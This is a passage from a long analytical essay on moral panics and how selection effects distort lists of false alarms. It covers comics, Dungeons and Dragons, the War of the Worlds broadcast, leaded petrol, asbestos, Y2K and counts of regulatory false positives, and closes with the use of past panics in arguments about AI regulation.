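Grady and Castro describe a rival cycle, also with four stages, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation. In "Trusting Beginnings", only experts know about a new tool. In "Rising Panic", campaigners, threatened industries, journalists and politicians repeat more and more extreme claims. In "Deflating Fears", the public tries the tool and finds that the campaigners exaggerated. By "Moving On",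 the old fears have been "exposed and ridiculed". On this account, people lose their fear because they learn that it was false, so the ridicule is deserved.

People do learn some things from their own experience. A mother whose son plays Dungeons and Dragons every Saturday for two years will notice that he has not lost his mind. But she cannot tell from her own household whether the game slightly raises the risk of something rare, which was the part of the charge that remained unresolved.

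Two of Grady and Castro's examples also fit Orben's cycle better than their own account. They describe how nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for suicide and madness, and they say that the authorities eventually conceded that books were not to blame. Their evidence that the panic was over includes a 1952 Vancouver newspaper, which lamented that a third of British children could not read and blamed films, television and radio. Blaming newer media does not show that the newspaper thought novels were harmless.

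Their other example is recorded music, which musicians feared would take their work. Grady and Castro say that by 1942 this fear was clearly unfounded. Yet they cite a study from that year which found that 796 American radio stations filled 55.9 per cent of their music time with recordings. Live players would presumably have filled some of that time otherwise. The musicians' union stopped its members from making records and lifted the ban only in return for royalties, so the dispute was settled without anyone having to conclude that the fear was false.

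The anti-comics campaign also ended in something like a settlement. Ash gives several reasons for its decline. The Comics Code removed most of what the campaigners had objected to, and television then took over the children's time and the critics' attention. The politicians who had investigated comics still believed that bad reading made children bad, but they moved on to other material. In May 1955 the Senate subcommittee turned to pornography, which Kefauver declared a "definite factor" in juvenile delinquency. The New York legislators' committee on comics renamed itself and began to study "offensive and obscene material" in general.

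The old suspicion of comics sometimes returned as a fear of Satanism. In the 1980s, police in a Chicago suburb arrested Michael Correa, who ran a comic shop, for selling obscene magazines. They also claimed to see "satanic influence" in many of his comics. An appeal court overturned his conviction in 1989.

Dungeons and Dragons also came to seem less alarming beside newer worries. In the BBC retrospective *The great 1980s Dungeons & Dragons panic*, Allison remarked that it was hard to imagine a game causing controversy in an age worried about internet pornography, cyber-bullying and drugs. He was probably right, but the comparison would make the game look tame even if it had harmed someone.

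### The children grew up

Adults who raise an alarm about children usually die before those children do, so the last people to remember it are the ones it was meant to protect. Many of them remember it as an attack on something they loved.

Ash says the losers wrote the history of the anti-comics movement. In 1965 the cartoonist Jules Feiffer published *The Great Comic Book Heroes*, partly as a reply to Wertham's claim that no adult felt sentimental about comics. Feiffer described university teachers and advertising men in their thirties who would pay up to fifty dollars for a first issue of *Superman* or *Batman*. "Ruined by Wertham," he wrote. "Ruined by growing up." William Gaines, whose horror comics had disappeared in 1954, spent decades telling interviewers that the senators and people like Wertham had wrecked the industry. The 1988 documentary *Comic Book Confidential* relied mostly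 on interviews with creators who were still angry.

Academic historians were slow to take an interest. When Amy Kiste Nyberg published the first thorough history of the Comics Code in 1998, she was disputing an account that "fan-historians" had already established. Ash also calls himself a fan, though not an uncritical one.

Some Dungeons and Dragons players became professional storytellers. *Dungeons and Dragons Was a Revolution for Junot Diaz* (2016) discusses a film about the alarm, in which well-known writers recall playing the game. One of them, the novelist Cory Doctorow, says the game taught him to argue with adults. According to WNYC's *How Dungeons and Dragons Caused a Media Panic*, some of those adults had told him that the game threatened his soul.

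The most widely seen version is *Stranger Things*, a Netflix series set in the 1980s whose young heroes play Dungeons and Dragons in a basement. Its creators, the brothers Matt and Ross Duffer, talk about their love of the game in Netflix Tudum's *How D&D Inspired ‘Stranger Things’ Season 4’s Villain*. For the fourth season they wanted to write about the fear of satanism. In Netflix Tudum's *The Duffers Talk Vecna Twist in ‘Stranger Things’ Season 4, Volume 1*, they say they based the club's Dungeon Master, Eddie, on Damien Echols, whom an Arkansas jury had convicted of murder after a trial full of talk about the occult. As Inverse describes the plot, a popular athlete wrongly blames the players for a series of supernatural horrors, and some of the townspeople hunt them down. Viewers have already seen the monster responsible, so they never have to consider whether the athlete might be right.

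Former players know what went on at the table, where most of the frightened parents had never sat. The parents' side is seldom told, but it is also easy to understand. The religious studies scholar Joseph Laycock, whom Geier interviewed for History.com, said that some of the old rule books had big red demons on the cover and page after page of incomprehensible tables inside. Many parents looked at them and decided it was "better safe than sorry".

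But the players whom film-makers interview are a selected group, just as Wertham's patients were, because film-makers meet them through their success. A boy who played and killed himself at sixteen cannot tell anyone whether the game mattered to him. Doctorow's memories are good evidence that an ordinary player could thrive, but they don't show whether the game harmed a rare few.

### How a movement shrank to one man

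Fredric Wertham joined the campaign against comics in 1948, eight years after Sterling North's newspaper attack. By then John F. Noll, a Catholic bishop in Indiana, had been fighting "indecent literature" for a decade through the National Organization for Decent Literature, which started with magazines and soon moved on to comics. Some Catholic schools burned comics. Town councils, police chiefs, Methodist ministers and parents' groups had their own reasons for joining, and often disagreed with one another. Ash complains that most retellings leave all these people out and present the campaign as Wertham's alone. Many people even believe his book *Seduction of the Innocent* brought about the Senate hearings, though it came out in the week they opened.

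Wertham was easy to cast as a villain. He was the best-known critic of comics, he said outrageous things, and according to Ash, he sounds on film like a sneering German villain from a Superman cartoon. Comics writers went on to portray him as one. In a 1988 Marvel comic, a demon is sent to a graveyard where a headstone reads "RIP Frederick Wertham". A 1993 *Simpsons* spin-off includes a Dr Hedrick Hertzmann, who turns out to be a rival publisher in disguise, and puts Richard Nixon in charge of the hearings.

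The parts of Wertham's life that did not fit this image were left out of the story. Volunteers ran his Harlem clinic for almost thirteen years, offering psychiatric care to poor black patients whom few other doctors would treat. The Library of Congress's guide to his papers lists files on civil rights and on the Delaware school segregation case, which the Supreme Court decided as part of *Brown v. Board of Education*. In 1973 he published a book on fanzines, the home-made magazines that fans, many of them comics readers, wrote for one another. Charles Hatfield, a comics scholar, told a reporter in 2010 that he was shocked to hear someone defend Wertham at a conference in 1995, and that he had never heard anyone do so before.

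The Library opened most of Wertham's papers to researchers that year. In *Seduction of the Innocent*, an article for the Library's bulletin, Allen (2010) put the word "villain" in quotation marks. Sara Duke, a curator at the Library, told Allen that historians would keep demonising Wertham until they could see him as a man of his time, part of a wider movement to protect children from adult life.

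Tilley found two years later that Wertham had altered his cases. Running a clinic for the poor does not excuse that or make his evidence more reliable. But the clinic does show that he was not a crank hostile to fun, and that the children in his book were the kind he spent much of his working life trying to help.

Remembering a movement as the work of one person makes the alarm look more foolish than it was. Discrediting Wertham's evidence was enough to defeat the case against comics only if the whole case came from him. If hundreds of people contributed to it, some of them sensible, a critic has to answer each of their arguments separately, including Hoult's comparison of delinquents with other children.

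Patricia Pulling has had similar treatment. *I Can Almost See the Orcas Coming After Me* calls her the public face of the hysteria, which is fair, but the schools that banned the game and the reporters who repeated her figures were not acting on her orders. Trithemius has been treated this way too. Grady and Castro use one pious sentence of his to represent all the monks who supposedly worried about the press, and do not mention that he had the treatise printed.

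### Harms that stopped counting

Late in 1954 Wertham attacked one-page stories, meant to improve their readers, that the publisher of Superman printed with the help of welfare organisations. He said they helped to advertise "the fascist Superman, the lesbian Wonder Woman and the homosexual Bat Man". Ash quotes the passage and notes Tilley's argument that many of Wertham's remarks about homosexuality originated with his colleague Hilde Mosse.

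Suppose Wertham had been right that Batman made some boys more comfortable with being gay. Most Americans in 1954 would have called that a serious harm, but many today would call it a good thing, so they can laugh at the warning without asking whether it came true.

Pulling's description of Dungeons and Dragons has aged in the same way. In the version Netflix reads out in a short film about the background to *Stranger Things*, she lists homosexuality among the game's subjects, together with murder, rape and cannibalism. Someone who hears that list now is likely to dismiss her for including homosexuality. This is understandable, but the other items are still terrible, and her main claim was about suicide, which frightens parents as much as it ever did.

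Changed values therefore explain why people dismiss the alarm over books better than why they dismiss the alarms over comics and Dungeons and Dragons. People still disapprove of juvenile crime. But the Victorians who denounced cheap novels were right that children would read enormous amounts of fiction. In 1885 the writer Josiah Leeds scolded public libraries for giving in to "the craving for fiction", which librarians now encourage with summer schemes.

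### Better stories than the facts

Netflix's short film portrays the players sympathetically and gets much of the history right. It also says that the campaign group BADD gave "support and consultation" to films that portrayed the game negatively, including *Mazes and Monsters* (1982).

The dates make this very unlikely. *The Satanic Panic*, an online history, says BADD was founded the year after the film. Some writers say 1982, but that would still have left Pulling only a few months, since her son died that June. Rona Jaffe had published the novel the film was based on in 1981, while he was still alive. Netflix also says that Pulling formed the group after courts had dismissed her lawsuits, but the first dismissal came in October 1983, so its account contradicts itself. *I Can Almost See the Orcas Coming After Me* goes further and says that Pulling inspired *Mazes and Monsters*. Both versions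 simplify the history by giving Pulling, its villain, too large a role.

The film's other mistake, about suicide, is more serious. It says that the CDC, the suicidology association and the National Safety Council investigated suicide among players, and that "the report" found it significantly lower than among other people their age. According to Stackpole, the CDC and the suicidology association had only seen no evidence of a link. He would surely have quoted a federal agency if one had found a lower rate, but he had to rely on his own calculations.

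The claim of a lower rate seems to have come from the players' side. In the letter that Retroist reprinted, the illustrator David Trampier calculated in 1985 that the suicide rate among players was 96 per cent below that of other teenagers, and concluded that the game saved lives. Like Stackpole, he treated the campaigners' list of cases as complete. Later retellings repeated the result without the arithmetic. In the forum thread *Satanic Panic = 60 minutes D&D special (1985)*, a post quotes a fan wiki that credits Stackpole with "conclusive evidence" of a lower rate. People who believe the evidence is conclusive could easily assume that an official body gathered it.

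Scholars and policy writers make mistakes too. Orben moves the 1954 comics hearings from the Senate to the House of Representatives and says they were about Superman, though the senators were mainly interested in crime and horror. Grady and Castro put Gutenberg in the fourteenth century. None of these mistakes is disgraceful, and the last two don't affect the argument. But the errors about BADD and the agencies make the campaigners look worse or the game look safer, and sympathetic readers have little reason to check them.

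### The night the Martians landed

Retellings can also exaggerate how frightened people were. The most famous American panic may be largely such an exaggeration.

On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio play based on H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*. Much of it was presented as news bulletins about Martians landing in New Jersey. The next morning's newspapers reported mass hysteria, and the event has been cited ever since as an example of how gullible crowds are. *Orson Welles's "War of the Worlds" Radio Broadcast*, on the university history site Origins, still says that it "set off a nationwide panic".

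The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow challenged this in *Slate* in 2013. In the extract Bunk published as *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic*, they call the panic "so tiny as to be practically immeasurable". Their best evidence is a ratings survey by the C. E. Hooper company, which telephoned 5,000 households during the play and asked what they were listening to. WNYC's *75 Years Ago, 'War Of The Worlds' Started A Panic* reports that 2 per cent named the play, Welles or something else that pointed to CBS, and that nobody said they were listening to a news broadcast.

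Pooley and Socolow blame the newspapers for the legend. Radio had been taking their advertising throughout the Depression, and the story gave them a chance to tell advertisers and regulators that radio could not be trusted with news. The trade journal *Editor and Publisher* warned that radio had yet to prove itself "competent to perform the news job".

A book by the psychologist Hadley Cantril then gave the story academic backing. Cantril belonged to a radio research project at Princeton that was short of finished work and needed its funders to renew their grant. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) describes how the project obtained $3,000 to study the broadcast, and how a colleague, Herta Herzog, did much of the early work by interviewing listeners chosen because they had been frightened. Her interviews could therefore show why some people believed in the Martians,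 but not how many did.

Retellings inflated the number of people who had acted on their fear. The publisher's summary of *The Invasion from Mars* (Cantril, 1940) says that at least a million people were frightened, and that several thousand of them ran into the street, drove away or called the police. Time's *Radio*, an early review, wrote of 1,200,000 listeners who "ran for the exits", looked down the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly. The review thus attributed strange behavior to more than a million people, while the summary described only several thousand as acting on their fear.

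Welles also changed his account of the broadcast. Smithsonian magazine's *The Infamous “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast Was a Magnificent Fluke* recounts that he told reporters the next morning he had never meant to deceive anyone. Years later, after the broadcast had made him famous, he said he had wanted to teach the public not to believe everything it heard on the radio, a claim his colleagues always denied.

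The same article takes a more moderate view than Pooley and Socolow. Some listeners did believe the play was real, especially those who tuned in late and heard no announcement that it was fiction until about forty minutes in. The entertainer Steve Allen remembered that he, his mother and his aunt believed it in a Chicago hotel until they burst into the lobby and found people smoking and dozing in their chairs. Socolow accepts that callers jammed some telephone exchanges, but he told WNYC Studios that it is reasonable to call the police to check a strange report.

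The Hooper survey does not rule out people like Allen. If none of 5,000 households took the play for news, the true share was probably below about six in 10,000. In a country of 130 million people, that could still mean as many as 80,000 believers, and the survey missed every home without a telephone. The survey is hard to reconcile with the figure of a million, but "practically immeasurable" reflects what the survey could detect more than how many people were frightened.

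Socolow thinks the legend lasts because it flatters us: "We feel superior to that audience." It is also hard to avoid repeating. Pooley and Socolow's own journal article, published in the same year as their *Slate* piece, describes Cantril's book in its opening summary as a study of "the mass panic sparked by" the broadcast.

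## Which alarms are missing from the list?

Comic books, Dungeons and Dragons and Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast all appear on lists of panics because people decided afterwards that the fear had been excessive. Hardly anyone calls a fear a moral panic if it turned out to be justified. People talk instead about a scandal or a public health disaster, and ask why nobody listened. A list of moral panics will therefore consist mostly of false alarms, even if most alarms turn out to be right.

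Someone who reads a list of panics sees the warnings that failed and very few that came true. The same kind of selection effect misled Wertham, who mostly saw children already in trouble.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that over some period people raised 200 alarms, of which 100 were right and 100 were wrong. Later generations call 60 of the wrong ones panics. They also use the word for 5 of the right ones, perhaps because the danger was real but campaigners exaggerated it. A historian who collects every "panic" from the period will find 65, and can work out what share of them were false:

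60 ÷ (60 + 5) = 0.92

So 92 per cent of the panics on the list were false, though half of all the alarms were right. This can happen even if the historian judged every case correctly, because the list leaves out the other 135 alarms, of which 95, or 70 per cent, were right.

The list of panics could consist mostly of false alarms even if nearly all alarms were right. Suppose 180 of 200 alarms were right, and people call 5 per cent of right alarms and 60 per cent of wrong ones panics. The list would then contain 9 right alarms and 12 wrong ones, so 57 per cent of the panics on it would be false alarms. If only 20 of the 200 were right, the figure would be 99 per cent. To estimate from the list what share of all alarms were right, one would need to know how often people call each kind of alarm a panic, and nobody seems to have measured that.

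The effect would be weaker if everyone used "moral panic" as Cohen did, for reactions to real dangers as well as imaginary ones. But even experts on moral panics hesitate to use the term when the danger is real, and several were reluctant to use it after September 11.

### Warnings filed under other names

The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, has published two volumes of case histories called *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. Most of the cases concern dangers that somebody pointed out long before governments acted.

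The alarm over leaded petrol is one. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to add tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines knocking. In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang in the air of busy streets. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, replied that it had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", but he was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes what happened next.

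In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within about a week, and another 35 had severe symptoms of lead poisoning. Workers at a DuPont plant called it "the house of butterflies" because so many of them hallucinated insects. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Mad gas claims third victim", and New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol.

The Surgeon General then called a conference, which met in Washington in May 1925. The industry's side spoke first, and the toxicologist Robert Kehoe said there was no evidence of harm to the public. In the afternoon Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that one could control conditions in a factory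 but not in a whole country.

Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God". Some public health scientists took the industry's side. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that if the petrol were dangerous, 27 months of sales would already have produced some poisonings. A week earlier he had written privately that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but feared that human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

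A committee of scientists studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still prove harmful and asked for further research, which the Public Health Service never carried out. For the next forty years, Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the studies. In one of them, Kehoe found lead in workers he had classed as unexposed, and concluded that it was natural and could not be very harmful. But these men worked in the same plant as the others, so his comparison group had also been exposed.

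In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, which it called "entirely safe". By the mid-1970s American cars were putting about 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air each year. Governments in America and Europe then began to phase out leaded petrol, and lead levels in children's blood fell quickly. Even small amounts of lead can impair a child's thinking and attention, and scientists have found no safe level.

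The 1924 scare over lead would fit well on a list of panics if lead had turned out to be harmless. It had lurid headlines, frightened officials, a hasty ban and experts who warned of a menace as serious as infectious disease. Goode treats heated language as a clue that people are overreacting, but newspapers also used it about lead, which was harmful.

Early warnings about asbestos drew much less attention. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and seen jagged particles like glass. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that nobody refuted these reports and that officials "simply ignored" them.

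The year after Deane's report, a London doctor named Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man said he was the only survivor of ten people from his workroom, but nobody checked what had happened to the other nine. Murray told a government inquiry about the case in 1906, but added that factories were now taking considerable trouble to keep the dust down. The inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

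By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In a study published in 1930, two British inspectors, Merewether and Price, found that 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more had asbestosis, a lung disease. Britain introduced dust regulations the next year, but prosecuted only two firms or individuals under them before 1969. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to stop him publishing.

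Britain decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, a century after Deane's warning, according to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to the series. Shortly afterwards, Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos would probably kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union over the following 35 years.

Deane's report on asbestos could never have become a famous panic, because hardly anyone noticed it. Lists of panics include only alarms that were loud enough for people to remember. Asbestos may be a poor comparison with comic books, which frightened millions of parents, for studying how crowds behave. But any estimate of how often warnings come true will be wrong if it leaves out the ones that people ignored.

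### Three attempts at a count

Critics of regulation have compiled lists of false alarms about health and the environment. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked the cases on these lists in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The precautionary principle says that governments should sometimes act on a suspected danger before anyone has proved it, and they wanted to test the common objection that this produces a lot of rules against harmless things.

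The researchers collected 88 supposed cases of over-regulation by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a handful of authors. The researchers counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had restricted the activity and scientists had later reached "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that it did not pose the suspected risk. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and turned to journal articles only if they found neither.

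Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume of *Late Lessons*, list all 88 cases with a verdict on each. The verdicts add up as follows:

- Real risks: 28. These include acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and asbestos in schools.
- Undecided: 32. The evidence was disputed or incomplete, as with the long-term use of mobile phones.
- Never regulated: 11. People raised an alarm, but no government acted on it.
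- Risk defined too narrowly: 7. The critics had dismissed one danger and overlooked others. For nuclear power, they had left out radioactive waste.
- Trade-offs: 6. Acting against one risk threatened to create another.
- Confirmed false positives: 4.

The first of the four was swine flu in 1976. The second was the 1977 decision to put warning labels on saccharin, after it caused bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in humans. The third was the American authorities' reluctance to approve food irradiation, which kills bacteria and which later reviews found safe for consumers. In the fourth case, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to ruin the crop as it had the year before. The blight came back but did far less damage.

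Hansen and colleagues started with 88 cases that somebody had already called false alarms, and confirmed four. From this they learned how far to trust the people who make such lists. They had no sample of alarms in general, so their result does not mean that 95 per cent of alarms are right. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments missed, although they had not counted those either.

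Their definition also excludes many false alarms in the ordinary sense. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no such link, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner class this as an alarm that led to no regulation. They class the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer the same way. The charges against Dungeons and Dragons could not have counted as a false positive either, even if they were entirely false, because the federal agencies refused to act against the game.

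However, the standard for a "real risk" was fairly easy to meet. *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply by the risk analyst Cox (2007), praises the idea of counting but objects that Hansen and colleagues called many uncertain risks real. They sometimes relied on a statistical association that might not have been causal, or took a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Showing that a risk exists also does not settle whether people were too worried about it. For example, Hansen and colleagues classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, though the government assessment that reported this damage found no known harm to most forests.

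Cox's criticism probably affects many of the 28 real risks and perhaps some of the 32 undecided cases, but it doesn't change the main finding about the lists. Their compilers had presented PCBs, Agent Orange and the thinning of the ozone layer as needless scares, and no plausible change in the criteria would make all three count as false alarms.

Some of the people who dismissed these dangers also had a reason to do so. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that companies recruited scientists and other experts to deny or cast doubt on risks from their products. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter in the series, covers tobacco companies' use of this tactic. In 2000, long after Doll had linked smoking to lung cancer, a critic still called the lung cancer risk from second-hand smoke a false alarm, but Hansen and colleagues classed it as real.

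Allan Mazur of Syracuse University had a better way of choosing cases. In 1977 Edward Lawless published a collection of public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971. Almost thirty years later, Mazur took the 31 that involved health warnings and asked which warnings had proved valid. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name, reports that 18 of them (58 per cent) had and 13 had not.

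Lawless could not have known the outcomes of many of his cases, so hindsight had much less influence on which ones he included. But he followed the news and chose from more than 200 cases without strict criteria, so he could have missed a great many small alarms. The verdicts are also open to dispute. Mazur thought the alarm over mercury in fish was false, whereas Hansen and colleagues classed it as a real risk.

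Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more likely to be true than those from a government official or a campaign group. Heavy publicity made a warning neither more nor less likely to be true. On his evidence, the headlines about "mad gas" and comic books are little help in judging whether either danger was real.

Green and Armstrong, in *The Global Warming Alarm*, reached a very different result. They searched the literature and asked experts for past alarms like the one over climate change. Of 71 suggestions, 26 met their criteria, and they judged none of the 26 forecasts accurate.

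The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the method but disputed the scores for the two cases he knew about. One was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and, by the usual estimate, causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong had scored this warning as wrong in direction, as though radon protected people. They scored the claim that electrical wiring causes cancer the same way, but Gelman thought it should count as no effect.

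The wording of their question may also have affected the result. They asked experts for cases of "widespread alarm over predictions of serious harm", and someone who hears "alarm" may think first of false ones. An expert asked for past warnings might have mentioned asbestos or leaded petrol.

These three counts cannot be usefully averaged. The proportion of warnings judged false ranges from 13 in 31 to 26 in 26, while Hansen and colleagues could confirm only 4 of the 88 cases that critics had picked as examples. Mazur's figure is the most believable of the three as an estimate for alarms in general, because he chose his cases before most of the answers were known, but it covers only health warnings that reached the American news over 24 years.

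### Bacon and the year 2000 bug

Successful precautions can make a true alarm look false, so that it is wrongly listed among the false ones. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which manufacturers add to bacon and other cured meats, can turn into cancer-causing chemicals called nitrosamines. Nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning, so the American authorities did not ban them. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture told bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which keeps nitrosamines from forming. Within a year of the start of inspections, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines.

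Two decades later, two critics listed nitrites among the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". Hansen and Tickner reply that the authorities had handled the risk sensibly. Nobody knows how many cancers the change prevented, if any. But modern bacon is free of nitrosamines because of the alarm, so their absence can't be evidence that the alarm was foolish.

The year 2000 bug is a harder case, because many countries did little about it and came to no great harm. The date errors in computer programs were real. Before 2000, the US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and government agencies had diverted about $100 billion to finding and fixing them. Britain spent an estimated £20 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*. Worldwide estimates ranged from $200 billion to $500 billion.

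Many people who worried about the Y2K bug also made a testable prediction. Nextgov (1999) reported that members of Congress had singled out China, Russia and Italy as countries likely to suffer most. In August 1999, American defence staff in Moscow learned that the Russian defence ministry had decided to skip a line-by-line review of its code because it was running out of time.

Russia was fine in January 2000. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an article from Slate, observed that Italy and Paraguay had spent little and seemed to have fared as well as the United States. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds South Korea to the countries that did little and had no serious trouble. Comparisons like this can expose a false alarm, and this one counted against the people who had worried about Y2K.

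The market research firm IDC estimated that the world had overspent on the millennium bug by $66 billion to $76 billion, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*. IDC based the estimate on interviews with 10,000 companies in 17 countries and on what had happened in places like Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's commission on the problem, told the journalist Chris Barton that the logic was flawed because those countries depended much less on technology. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* made the same point and added that people there were more used to coping when things went wrong.

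Logan's reply works for Vietnam but not for Italy or South Korea, which were rich countries with many computers. They may have benefited from repairs that others had paid for, since software companies sent corrected versions of their programs worldwide. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* reports that the American firm Motorola helped its Asian suppliers look for faults and paid for overtime to keep paging and radio networks running in Italy.

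If repairs spread in this way, countries that spent little don't clearly show what would have happened if nobody had done anything. Similarly, a child who skips a vaccination may stay healthy because everyone else at school has had it. But banks, factories and government departments also used programs written specially for them, which no outside company would have corrected, and these seem to have caused few serious problems in the countries that did little.

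The Y2K bug put some satellites out of action for hours, and a New York man was billed $91,000 in late fees on a rented video. Rankin says in *Rankin On Thursday* that The Gambia had major problems on the night of the date change. These failures show that the bug could do damage, but not that it could have brought down a modern economy.

Even IDC's estimate implies that most of the money was well spent. IDC put the waste at up to $76 billion worldwide, which is 38 per cent of the lowest estimate of total spending and 15 per cent of the highest. For the United States, it put the waste at up to $41 billion of the roughly $100 billion spent.

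The year 2000 bug was therefore probably several alarms that turned out differently. The warning that computers would misread dates unless somebody repaired them was true, and programmers averted much of the harm. The warning that unprepared countries would face serious disruption was mostly false. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, admitted as much when he said the Pentagon may have assumed the rest of the world did business as Americans did. The experience of Italy and South Korea counts against the wilder predictions of general collapse, though nobody can be certain because repairs were spread out.

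### Famous prophets and forgotten scares

Other selection effects make warnings look more reliable than they are. People like stories about someone who was right and whom the authorities ignored. In Henrik Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People* (1882), a doctor discovers a health hazard in his town, and the townspeople turn on him because the truth would be bad for business. Needleman and Gee compare real scientists with him, as do Gee and Greenberg. The European Environment Agency opens its first volume with the factory inspector Lucy Deane's warning about asbestos dust. An inspector who had warned about a dust that proved harmless would be unlikely to be quoted there.

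The agency's own collection is as one-sided as any list of panics, and a reader who knew only its first volume would conclude that early warnings always come true. Every case in that volume was a danger that somebody had warned about and governments had neglected. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions but found none they considered suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the year 2000 bug as a case they thought might be worth examining later.

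Small false alarms are also easy to forget. Hansen and Tickner found so little written about the corn blight alarm that they could not answer all their questions about what had gone wrong. Yet it was one of their four confirmed false positives, and it had changed what American farmers planted for a year. Alarms that lasted a week in a local newspaper must have left far fewer records. If a scientist wrote privately to warn a ministry about something harmless and was ignored, there may be no record at all.

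In the invented example, suppose that besides the 200 recorded alarms there were 1,000 minor ones, all wrong and now forgotten. Then only 100 of 1,200 alarms were right, or about 8 per cent, and the historian who assumed that half were right would be badly mistaken. But some true warnings have also disappeared, because the people who were harmed never learned what had harmed them. Murray's patient knew that nine of his workmates had died, but he was unusual in finding a doctor who wrote it down.

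It is hard to say which of these distortions is larger, and it probably depends on the subject. People may forget a false warning about a chemical sooner than one about something children enjoy, because those children can tell the story for the rest of their lives.

### A warning nobody could look back on

The historical record cannot include a prediction of human extinction that came true, because no historians would be left to write it down. Anyone who looks back on past warnings of extinction will therefore find that extinction did not happen.

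If 1,000 inhabited planets each faced a danger with a 50 per cent chance of wiping out their people, about 500 would survive, and the historians on all 500 would record that the warnings came to nothing. If the chance were only 1 per cent, about 990 would survive, and their historians would write the same thing. Historians therefore couldn't tell from the record of failed warnings whether their planet had been safe or lucky.

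A historian who did not know which group her planet belonged to might argue that it was probably in the safer one, since more of those planets survive. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is valid. Even if it is, she could not treat the unbroken run of failed predictions like a run of failed weather forecasts, because a forecaster who correctly predicts a storm can survive to report it.

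This does not make any particular prediction of extinction more believable. If a preacher says that the world will end on a certain date, people who are alive the next day know that he was wrong. The problem also doesn't extend to disasters that leave plenty of survivors, such as epidemics, wars and famines, because the survivors can count how often the warnings were right. Historians can also study near misses and smaller accidents, which may show how dangerous something is without the worst outcome having to happen.

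## How are past panics used in arguments about AI?

In June 2023 the American investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay for people who were "freaking out" about artificial intelligence. Andreessen (2023) wrote that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic, and that AI was now causing a "full-blown" one. He called moral panics "a social contagion" and irrational by nature. He also acknowledged that many new technologies had led to bad outcomes, and that a panic did not mean there was nothing to worry about.

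Andreessen wanted to influence politicians. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he told a podcast he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He also had money at stake. His venture capital firm, a16z, published the essay on its website, and the essay ends by saying that he and the firm are thrilled to back as many AI engineers as they can.

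Only part of his argument is historical. After describing the panic, he goes through five fears about AI and gives separate reasons for dismissing four of them. He accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. Others who make the comparison rely more on history.

### Investors, a think tank and an archive

Grady and Castro published their account of the panic cycle a month before Andreessen's essay. One of their lessons for policymakers is headed "This Time Is Not Different", and they want governments to "hit pause" on new laws aimed at generative AI until the panic has passed. Their employer, the Center for Data Innovation, is part of a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund.

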